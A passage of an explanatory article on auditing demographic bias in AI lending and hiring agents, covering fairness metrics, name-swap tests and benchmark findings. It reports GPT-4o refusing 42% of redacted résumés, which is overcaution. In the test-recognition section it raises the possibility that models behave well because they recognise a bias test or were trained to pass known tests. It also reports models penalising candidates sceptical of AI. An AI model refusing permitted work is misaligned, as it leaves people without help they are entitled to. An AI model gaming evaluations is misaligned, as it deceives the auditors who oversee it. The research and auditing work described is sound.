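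With thousands of applicants, even minor gaps between groups become statistically significant, so *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the ratio of selection rates. For example, with 10,000 people per group, selection rates of 60% and 58% differ by 2.9 standard errors, but their ratio is 0.97.

The ratio also depends on how common approvals are. If the agent advanced 95% of men and 80% of women, the gap would still be 15 points, but the ratio would pass at 0.84, even though women would be four times as likely as men not to advance. The bank should report both groups' rates as well as the ratio.

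Combining different kinds of decision can hide a gap completely. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* argues that an audit of a company whose software screens applicants for many employers should analyse each position separately. The same problem would arise if the bank also used its agent for car loans:

| Loan type | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 40 of 50 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 0.75 |
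| Personal | 60 of 150 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Combined | 100 of 200 (50%) | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 1.05 |

Women do worse on both loans but better overall, because most of them applied for the loan that is easier to get.

### Comparing error rates

Selection rates don't account for whether applicants qualify. If 60% of men and 45% of women met the bank's policy, an agent that applied the policy without error would have an impact ratio of 0.75.

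The bank can compare error rates to separate the agent's mistakes from differences between applicants. One measure, which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the equal opportunity difference, covers only people who should get the favourable decision. It is the share of them who get it in the disadvantaged group minus the share in the privileged group. If the agent advances 95% of the men who should advance and 80% of the women who should, the difference is −15 percentage points. A stricter standard, equalized odds, also requires the agent to wrongly advance the same share of unqualified people in each group.

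Both measures need a reference answer for every applicant. The bank can get one from its written policy, but the policy may be unfair. Repayment would be a better test of the policy, but the bank never observes it for applicants it declined.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The bank might reasonably want an approval to mean the same thing for every group, so that people the agent advances are equally likely to repay. It might also want equal error rates. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that an imperfect system generally cannot achieve both if the groups have different base rates. In lending, a group's base rate is the share of its applicants who would repay. The quantities are linked by

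FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where

- p is the base rate;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of advanced applicants who would repay;
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who would repay but do not advance;
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who would default but advance anyway.

Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. In both groups, the agent advances 80% of the people who would repay, and 80% of the people it advances would repay.

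| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay and advance | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Would default but advance | 12 of 40 (30%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| Advanced applicants who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |

The applicants the agent advances are equally likely to repay in both groups, but an applicant who would default is more than twice as likely to advance in group A. The bank could make the agent advance 20% of would-be defaulters in each group, which is 8 people in group A and 12 in group B. Then 86% of the applicants it advances in group A would repay, but only 73% in group B.

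Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had called it biased because it rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. Other researchers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool whose scores were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

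Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. If the probabilities are calibrated within a group, their average equals the group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would not. Then

p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

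Balanced errors require x and y to be the same for both groups. If x is less than 1, only one value of p satisfies the equation, so the groups must have equal base rates. If the base rates differ, x must be 1 and y must be 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to loan officers as well as software.

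The exception for perfect prediction helps the bank test whether an agent complies with its written policy. Nobody can predict repayment perfectly, but a program can work out what the policy requires from the figures in a file. An agent that followed the policy exactly would have no errors against it in any group, so the bank does not have to choose between these measures for this test. It still has to choose when deciding whether the policy itself is fair. That choice depends partly on who should bear the consequences of mistakes, so Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

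### When the bank does not know applicants' race

Lenders often lack the data for these comparisons. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, guidance from a US bank regulator, explains that lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Exceptions include required monitoring and self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance.

A common substitute for recorded race data is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. But *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that such estimates alone generally cannot establish the size of a gap between racial groups' outcomes.

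A simple case using only addresses shows why. Suppose 100 applicants live in North, where 80% are Black and 20% are white, and 100 live in South, where the shares are reversed. The agent advances 44 people from North and 56 from South. At least two explanations fit these figures:

- The agent treats everyone from the same area alike. Black applicants then advance 46.4% of the time and white applicants 53.6%, a gap of 7.2 points.
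- In both areas, the agent advances 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, a gap of 20 points.

If the bank labels everyone in North as Black and everyone in South as white, it gets a gap of 12 points, which is wrong under either explanation. It could instead count each North applicant as 80% Black and 20% white, and do the reverse for South. This gives 7.2 points, which is correct only under the first explanation.

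Chen, Kallus and Mao (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, tested both methods on mortgage applications, using location to estimate race. Assigning each person to one group usually overestimated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off. The weighted method tended to underestimate it. A more accurate proxy may not solve the problem, since *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites research that found a proxy's accuracy was only weakly related to the accuracy of the measured gap. Where the law allows, the bank would do better to ask a sample of applicants their race as part of a self-test and keep their answers from the agent.

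### Changing only the name

A name-swap test avoids the missing-data problem because the bank chooses the names. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers matched résumés under different names. The bank can likewise submit Dana Reed's file under the names "Emily Walsh" and "Greg Walsh".

The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the decision differs. If the bank submits each of 200 applications twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and 20 pairs get different decisions, the flip rate is 10%. If 16 of those pairs favour the man and four favour the woman, the net effect is six percentage points in men's favour, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. A 10–10 split would give the same flip rate but no evidence of bias towards either sex, so the bank should also report how many pairs favour each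 sex.

The score difference measures how far a score moves when only the name changes. It can reveal bias even when the decision stays the same. If a hiring agent advances everyone who scores above 60, a candidate who scores 90 under one name and 75 under another advances either way, but the lower score could matter later if the employer ranks the candidates. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) uses matched cases to audit software that grades call-centre staff. Besides identity, the audit varies other details, including how formally staff speak and whether their past scores were rising or falling.

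Names signal other things besides race and sex. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers what 30 names suggested to them. They always identified the intended race, but they also associated Black-coded names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, and white-coded names in none. They read Hispanic-coded names as foreign-born in 95% of ratings, and found some names less familiar or harder to pronounce. If an agent scores "Lakisha Washington" lower than "Emily Walsh", the test cannot show whether the agent responded to race or to perceived class. For a lender, this mainly affects how the lower score is explained, because neither is a good reason to decline a loan.

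A test may find no effect even when an agent is biased. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that stating a person's gender or background affected decisions more than giving only a name. An agent might also ignore names but penalise certain postcodes. Swapping names would then not change any decisions, but the impact ratio could still be low.

The lack of a statistically significant difference does not show that any difference is small. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) addresses this with an equivalence test. The study changed defendants' names in 155 court cases, running each case under eight combinations of race and sex. The test supported the conclusion that the assistant's accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points in either direction. The bank could choose a similar limit before testing, based on the largest difference it would tolerate.

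### Comparing the spread with the right noise floor

A name-swap test has to measure the effect of the names in the same way as the noise floor, which is the variation between identical runs. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues divided the average gap between the highest and lowest scores under six names by the average difference between two identical runs. They got about 2.4 and interpreted this as substantial bias. Nearly all of that apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of scores.

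The same problem occurs with fair dice. Two rolls differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six rolls differ by 4.1, because six rolls give more chances of an unusually high or low result.

To derive the correction, suppose names have no effect and an application's score varies randomly. Let F(x) be the chance that one run scores x or less. The spread of k runs includes the point x unless every score is above it or every score is at or below it, so the chance of including x is

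1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k

Adding up this chance over all values of x gives the expected spread:

E[spread] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

For normally distributed variation with standard deviation σ, the result is 1.128σ for two runs and 2.534σ for six, about 2.25 times as large.

If two identical runs of a scoring agent differ by four points on average, the scores for six names should spread over about nine points even without bias. The bank could multiply the two-run difference by 2.25 before comparing, but that multiplier assumes scores follow a bell curve. Real scores may not, so Morla and colleagues prefer to estimate the six-run noise floor from repeated runs.

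Yes-or-no decisions need a correction too. If an agent advances an application in 10% of runs regardless of the name, two runs disagree 18% of the time, while six runs include at least one disagreement 47% of the time, or 2.6 times as often. Comparing names two at a time avoids this inflation.

### What AgentFairBench tested

*AgentFairBench* contains short synthetic profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile leaves out age, pronouns, location and anything else that might reveal the person's identity. The researchers submit each profile to the model under six names, one for each combination of race or ethnicity (white, Black or Hispanic) and gender (male or female). The model returns a decision and a score. In lending, for example, the decision is whether to approve the loan, and the score is an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5.

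They tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, collecting 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026. Haiku and Llama handled all three domains under five sets of instructions:

- decide directly;
- decide directly, with extra text that does not ask for reasoning;
- reason step by step first;
- simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic;
- say whether more information is needed, then decide provisionally.

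Sonnet and Fable handled only hiring, with the direct and debate instructions. In total, there were 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions. Each combination used 12 or 24 profiles, with two or three runs under each name.

Every condition in the benchmark is a single model call, including the simulated debate, so the benchmark does not test full agents, despite its title. No tools run, so a model that asks for more information never receives any. The results show how names affect a model's decision on a short written profile, but not how bias might build up over an agent's successive steps.

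### What AgentFairBench found

The correction removed most of the apparent bias. Of 40 comparisons, some with overlapping data, 32 exceeded the noise floor with the faulty method and 10 with the corrected one. Most of those 10 came from Llama runs that varied so little that the ratio was unreliable.

Of the 34 main combinations, 23 had a usable noise floor. Their median ratio was 0.88, where 1 means changing the name produced as much spread as rerunning with the same name. The confidence interval was entirely above 1 for two combinations and entirely below 1 for eleven. Bias can only widen the expected spread, so ratios reliably below 1 suggest that the noise floor was too high there. If so, this measure could have missed small effects.

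Morla and colleagues therefore also used a test that does not need a noise floor. They shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data produced a gap between group averages as large as the real one. The two combinations with unusually wide spreads showed no statistically significant gap on this test. Names may have affected individual scores there, but no group consistently did better or worse.

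In hiring, four combinations of model and instructions showed a consistent group difference after correction for the 34 tests: Sonnet with each set of instructions, Fable with the debate, and Llama deciding directly. In all four, white men's names had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group's on a 100-point scale. The standard deviation of the group effect was 16% to 31% of that between identical runs.

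This direction is less certain than the existence of some difference, because the test shows that group labels matter, not which group is at a disadvantage. White men's names were also among the hardest for the volunteers to pronounce, although the direction held in three of the four combinations after the names with the least fluent surname were removed. Two Haiku results narrowly missed significance, with white men lowest in one and Black men in the other.

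Only one of the 34 impact ratios was below 0.80. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced profiles with white men's names in 50% of runs and those with Black women's names in 64.6%, a ratio of 0.77. The test used only 24 invented profiles, so this result is a reason to test further but not an estimate of how Sonnet treats real applicants.

The study found no significant group differences in lending or triage. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one. With 12 profiles and three runs, it had a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations in one group, but only a 48% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. Haiku also approved 94% of the borderline loans, which left little room for a name to change the decision. Llama's results are better evidence against bias, because it approved only 56% of those loans and still showed no consistent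 group difference.

Asking for reasoning or a debate did not consistently increase the effect of names. To detect moderate effects, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs under each name. The set of profiles should include many borderline applications, because a name is unlikely to change the decision on an applicant who clearly qualifies.

### Bias before the final decision

The loan agent could treat men and women differently even if its last step is unbiased. Suppose 10% of each sex overstate their income enough to require referral, and the agent checks every woman's income but only 70% of men's. Out of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, it would refer 100 women and about 70 men. It would judge the other 30 men on their stated income and could wrongly advance some of them. Each decision would follow from the figures the agent had, so the bank would find the bias only by comparing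 how often the agent checked men's and women's incomes.

*BiasBusters* (2025) studies bias in how agents choose between tools, but not demographic bias. A tool's results can also be less accurate for some groups. If the income-check tool missed wages paid into a second account, it would understate income for any group that more often had two employers. A name-swap test with stored tool results would not detect this, because every version of the application would receive the same figure.

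Bias can also appear in how often an agent asks for more evidence. An agent that asks women for extra payslips slows their applications, and some women may give up before it reaches a decision. In the *AgentFairBench* hiring test, Haiku asked for more information in 10 of 60 runs with Black women's names (16.7%) and 5 of 60 with white women's names (8.3%). The difference is only five runs, and the shuffling test found no evidence of a group effect.

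Equal final approval rates can hide a difference in how often the agent refers each group to a loan officer. Suppose the agent advances 60% of men and refers 4%, while it advances 48% of women and refers 20%. If loan officers advance three-quarters of the referred applicants, 63% of each group advance in the end. The final impact ratio is 1.00, but women are five times as likely to wait for an officer. The bank should compare referral rates and waiting times as well as outcomes, and account for which cases the policy required the agent to refer.

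Bias can also enter through the identity that a company gives the agent. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found that assigning agents demographic personas unrelated to their tasks reduced performance by up to 26.2%. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) identified 506 everyday decisions in which such personas led to significant differences. When 500 people chose which differences most deserved review, they often relied on their own stereotypes to judge whether a difference seemed plausible for the group. The bank should therefore set its criteria for investigating a difference before reviewers see which group it affects.

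To test the whole trajectory, the bank has to change the name everywhere the agent can see it. If Reed's application has a new name but her credit file does not, the agent may refer her because the records do not match. The court study did this by replacing names across every page of each case. The bank can then use the traces to compare lookups, requests, referrals and decisions with those from repeated runs under the original name. Because checking more steps produces more false alarms, the bank should again divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of measures.

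## What have bias tests of current models found?

Bias tests of language models have produced conflicting results, even about which groups the models favour. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can match résumés to job descriptions. Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of the comparisons. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes another early study, in which names associated with Black women received the least favourable advice.

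Other researchers found the opposite. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, reported moderate differences by race and sex, which Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, classes as favouring women and ethnic minorities. Lukk also describes a study that found both patterns in GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, which favoured women when choosing between candidates but estimated lower salaries for them.

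### Five models and three kinds of decision

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether such conflicts come from how the test question is posed. Lukk had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests for charitable aid one at a time, but placed some minority groups lower when ranking the requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, sending 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

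The researchers took 12 profiles for each domain from AgentFairBench and tested each profile with 40 different names, covering men and women in four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked profiles in lists of four, with ties allowed. In the main ranking test, the four profiles differed in quality. Each group's names appeared equally often at every quality level and every place in the list, so no single request looked like a bias test.

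The plan included 36 comparisons. For each domain and kind of decision, it compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's. No difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The table shows the hiring results for Black names compared with white names. A positive figure means Black names fared better, and the last column gives the smallest difference that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

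| Kind of decision | Difference | 95% interval | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 | 0.064 points |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Ranking of four | +0.03 places | −0.15 to +0.20 | 0.25 places |
| Ranking, with extra cases | +0.008 places | −0.044 to +0.060 | 0.074 places |

The ratings are slightly higher for Black names. In lending, the difference was 0.045 points, equivalent to one rating in 22 being a point higher. In a single comparison, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, but it narrowly misses the significance threshold corrected for 36 comparisons. The hiring ratings differ in the same direction, so a small real advantage seems likelier than none.

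The yes-or-no result looks very precise for a test with 12 profiles, which suggests that the models nearly always gave a profile the same answer whatever the name. Names may not affect these models' decisions, or few of the 12 profiles may have been borderline enough for a name to change the answer.

The original ranking test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the 0.067 places that Lukk reported for Asian names. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added 600 lists, which ruled out an average difference of more than 0.052 places between Black and white names in hiring. They did not add lists to the lending and triage tests, which had detection limits of 0.13 and 0.23 places and so could have missed a penalty of the size Lukk reported.

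The researchers planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings to check that their method could detect bias. The method measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19. It measured gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with margins of error too wide to exclude zero. The method can find large biases, but this check gives little assurance that it can find effects as small as those in dispute.

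Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the margins of error overlap too much to establish that list position matters more.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found a mistake in their own test design. When they reworded the instructions, Black names appeared to lose 0.32 rating points, but the effect was only 0.01 points when the same applications were compared under both wordings. In that part of the test, Black names were mostly on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. The bank would make the same mistake if it gave each name a different set of applications instead of putting every name on every application.

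### Can models recognise a bias test?

Some ranking tests show a model four copies of one application under four different names. Vohra and Ravikiran included such transparent tests, then showed each model its request in a new session and asked what the request was for. The models called it a fairness test 100% of the time when they could choose from a list of purposes and 89% of the time when they answered in their own words.

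All five models ranked the four copies of the application as equal every time. They also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. The models may have recognised the test and behaved well, in which case the result would not predict how they treat real applicants. But a tie was also the sensible answer, since the applications were otherwise identical and the instructions allowed ties. A ranking test whose purpose is obvious therefore can't show whether a model is unbiased or only behaving well for the test.

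Asking a model about the purpose of a test is unreliable. When given the list of purposes, models called 70% of the disguised rankings fairness tests, but also 74% of control rankings that contained no racial difference. The list apparently suggested the answer, because models identified only 2% of the disguised rankings when they had to state the purpose in their own words.

The agent should be less likely to notice the bank's name-swap test, because it sees Dana Reed's application under one name at a time. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models a single application and asked an open question about its purpose, none of the answers called it a fairness test.

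### Why have the results conflicted?

Newer models are one plausible explanation. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models the same task of deciding whether to advance a candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings, and the candidates in each pair differed only in whether their names were associated with Black or white people. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with white-associated names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured candidates with Black-associated names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models with results for sex favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

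Because the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that models differ, but weaker evidence of a trend over time, since only one of the models dates from 2023. Lukk lists a 2023 study in which Claude 2.0 already favoured women and minorities, so not every older model behaved like GPT-3.5.

Gao and colleagues and Vohra and Ravikiran both tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it advanced candidates with Black-associated names about one point more often, while the average over Vohra and Ravikiran's five models was close to zero. These results are compatible because Gao and colleagues used 6,006 job postings instead of 12 profiles, which gave them many more close cases in which a name could change the answer.

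The test format is another explanation. Lukk tested 14 models on 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. When rating requests one at a time, the models scored Black applicants 0.09 points higher than white applicants on a five-point scale. When ranking requests, they put Asian applicants 0.067 places lower than white applicants and showed no effect for Black applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. When they reran Lukk's requests on their five models, both effects had the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. The reversal may therefore be specific to Lukk's materials.

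Format also matters because comparing candidates introduces order effects. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked four models to choose the stronger of two résumés. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. These two models tended to choose later candidates, while Vohra and Ravikiran's models tended to choose the first, so the bank could not correct for order with a fixed adjustment. It can avoid order effects by having its agent decide each application separately.

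The direction of gender bias may also depend on the kind of decision. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 advanced women to interview 2.12 points more often than men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked a DeepSeek model, possibly a different version, to estimate salaries. When they changed only the name, title and pronouns, its estimates were about 1.5% higher for men.

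A third explanation is that most tests are unrealistic. Real applications contain more signs of identity than a name. Keita and colleagues therefore also varied memberships and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, on 2,484 résumés. Five mostly older models, each acting as two kinds of recruiter, estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. In a follow-up on 300 résumés, the descriptive words raised the estimates in all eight combinations of model and recruiter, while the name, title and pronouns clearly did so in only four. A test that changes only names would miss much of this gap, although an employer may also learn something about the job a person can do from words such as "technical lead".

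Other details can carry similar information. *Beyond the Name* (2026) studied whether models can recover ethnic background from résumés without names, but cautions that this ability doesn't prove that ethnic background affects their decisions. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that bias linked to educational background persisted in newer models. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which, when the instructions included realistic context, interview rates differed by up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. That gap is much larger than those in the simpler tests, so realistic tests deserve more attention.

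When models divided $10,000 among identical requests under different names, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests described different situations, it did so in only 2% of the racial comparisons, and the average gap between white and other applicants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests this may be partly because developers have trained models on the kinds of bias test that researchers use.

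This is weak evidence of hidden bias. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random variation alone would produce a positive figure once the models stopped splitting equally. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no significant group differences in their disguised rankings, where this kind of bias should have appeared. The models may still have been trained to pass known tests, but nobody can confirm that without access to the training data.

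The best-supported finding is that bias varies between models and between the decisions they make. Some early tests found an advantage for white men, but most current models do not show it. When recent tests of interview and approval decisions find that names have an effect, it usually favours women or minorities by a few points at most. The loan decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues studied fit this pattern. But an average effect near zero does not show that a particular model is unbiased for a particular job.

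### Flattering details and attitudes to AI

Details unrelated to race or sex can distort an agent's choices much more. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the best of several papers, products or job candidates. They then added a persuasive or irrelevant detail to one of the weaker options and measured how often the model still chose the best one.

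| Detail added to a weaker option | Model | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper: authors from a famous laboratory | Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 57% |
| Product: high sales | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 62.5% |
| Candidate: recommended by a chief executive | Gemini 3 Pro | 83.5% | 41.5% |
| Candidate: irrelevant text | DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 51% |

Moving a weaker option to the start or end of the list changed accuracy by at most 3.5 points, so order mattered little here. The effect of irrelevant text is the clearest sign of a fault. The effect of a chief executive's recommendation is less clearly a fault, because a recommendation could be real evidence of ability and the model had no way to detect that the researchers had invented it. The exact sizes of the effects are also doubtful. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on unaltered hiring cases ranged from 56.5% to 91% in different parts of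 the study, so a change of ten points may mean little.

Irrelevant text reduced GPT-4o's accuracy most when the candidates were closely matched. When the weaker candidates met two of three hiring criteria, accuracy fell from 85% to 71.5%. It stayed at 98.5% when they met only one.

Tang and colleagues also tested two remedies. In hiring tasks, a fake recommendation lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.5 points, but by only 2 points when the model's instructions included a warning. Training on 50 examples raised one small model's accuracy in the presence of irrelevant text from 47% to 61%, but left another's at 60%.

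Models also respond to what candidates think of AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of the introduction to each of 566 résumés: one trusting AI, one neutral about it, one sceptical of it and one that didn't mention it. Seven models then chose between versions of the same résumé, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers scored each matchup as wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons.

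Every model chose the neutral version of a résumé more often than the sceptical one, with scores from 16 to 81. GPT-4o scored 79, which would mean choosing the neutral version about 90% of the time if there were no ties. Trusting versions had no consistent advantage over neutral ones, with scores from −34 to +37. The main effect is therefore a penalty for scepticism, even though the sceptical versions had a professional tone and stressed checking AI's work. Choosing between nearly identical résumés exaggerates such preferences, and Mao and colleagues found that real differences in qualifications limited the effect.

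Their remedies had inconsistent effects. Telling GPT-4o to ignore attitudes to AI changed a preference of 37 for trusting over neutral versions into a preference of 42 for neutral ones. Scoring skills, impact and professionalism separately from attitude reduced the advantage of trusting versions over those that didn't mention AI from 81 to 14, but increased the penalty for sceptical versions, against the same comparison group, from 13 to 63.

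*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with statements about work. All ten favoured AI-assisted hiring over hiring by people alone, and they also favoured female managers and older workers. Agreeing with a general statement is different from deciding on a candidate, so these answers justify running a decision test but cannot replace one.

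### What is still missing?

None of these studies followed a company's agent through real cases. Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit some decisions as tool calls, which made no detectable difference, but each decision was still a single step in which the model did not choose which records to check or when to ask for more evidence. The published results therefore cannot show whether an agent checks some groups' incomes more often than others'. Few outside researchers could obtain the records needed to study an agent's real cases.

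Published tests also concentrate on race and sex in the United States, partly because names signal them easily, while age and disability need other cues. Roy and colleagues extended name tests to India by comparing surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which the country's constitution protects, with other surnames. They found no significant overall effect. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same résumé a score of 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", but the researchers picked out such examples after the test, and others showed the opposite pattern.

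## Which methods reduce bias, and how well do they work?

The most dependable way for a deployer to reduce bias is to withhold from the model any information the decision does not need. Instructing the model to be fair is easier but often fails under realistic conditions. Editing the model's internal activity has worked better than instructions, but it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

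### Removing names

The simplest change is to delete applicants' names before the model reads their files. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a Japanese setting. The researchers put 12 men's and 12 women's names on 60 résumés and had five models score each version from 1 to 10. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. In the four models that could be compared with and without names, removing the names shrank the gap from 0.139 points to almost nothing.

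The result was almost inevitable because the name was the only difference between the two versions, so replacing it with a placeholder made them identical. Even then, the models gave the identical files different scores 17% of the time. The result confirms that the models were responding to names, but it doesn't show that removing names is enough when a file contains other clues.

GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted résumés, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. The remedy therefore failed on the model that had shown the largest gap of the five. Replacing the name with an application number might avoid this, but the bank would have to test it.

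Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether models could identify ethnicity and sex from résumés without names. They wrote 100 such résumés for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Models could identify both ethnicity and sex almost perfectly. They could infer ethnicity from languages alone, but needed a combination of activities, volunteering and hobbies to infer sex.

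These details also affected the outcomes. Across 18 models, résumés with details typical of Chinese men usually ranked highest, and those with details typical of Indian and Malay candidates ranked lowest. The average gap between the best and worst of the eight groups was six to seven percentage points. Chance alone would produce some gap, but the models agreed on the order of the groups much more than chance would explain. The details, such as volunteering at a mosque, were deliberately stereotypical, so real résumés would probably produce smaller effects.

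### Postcodes and employment gaps

A detail that reveals group membership is called a proxy. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that models still offered different loan rates when the only sign of an applicant's race was the university they attended.

The loan files contain proxies too. Dana Reed's pay deposits were low because she had been on unpaid leave. Suppose 12% of women who apply have a recent employment gap, mostly from maternity leave, compared with 2% of men. If half of all applicants are women, about 86% of applicants with a gap are women, so removing Reed's name would not hide her sex very well.

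Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes measuring proxies by the ratio of those two rates, known as the Bayes factor. Here it is 12/2, or 6. The share of people with the detail who belong to the group is then

Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where B is the Bayes factor and π is the group's share of all applicants. If only 20% of applicants were women, the same employment gap would give a share of 60%. A rule that flagged details only above a fixed share, such as 80%, would therefore miss proxies for smaller groups. Sharma sets one Bayes factor for every group instead. A postcode where 80% of applicants are Black, when half of all applicants are, has a Bayes factor of 4.

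The usual objection to removing proxies is that they may also be relevant to the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a postcode that predicts both default and racial origin, and cites the argument that withholding such details makes decisions less accurate. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, suggests adjusting a proxy instead of dropping it. For example, a lender could cap the length of credit history, so that a very long one no longer reveals an applicant's age. This approach suits a conventional model with a fixed list of fields better than an agent that reads free text.

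For the loan agent, the objection applies to only some details. The bank's policy uses only income and repayments, so removing the postcode doesn't reduce accuracy against that policy. The pay deposits have to stay, even though they reveal the employment gap, because the bank needs them to verify income. Ordinary software can hold the name and address and use them to look up the credit file, while the model receives only an application number. The software would also have to remove employers' names and addresses from bank statements wherever the policy doesn't require them.

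*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that removing neighbourhood data from mortgage applications could reduce bias considerably. The researchers took 8,373 real applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and gave each one to four small open models twice, once with the original area's income level and minority share and once with those of a mostly white area with similar income. Three of the four models denied the original version more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas but 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from white areas.

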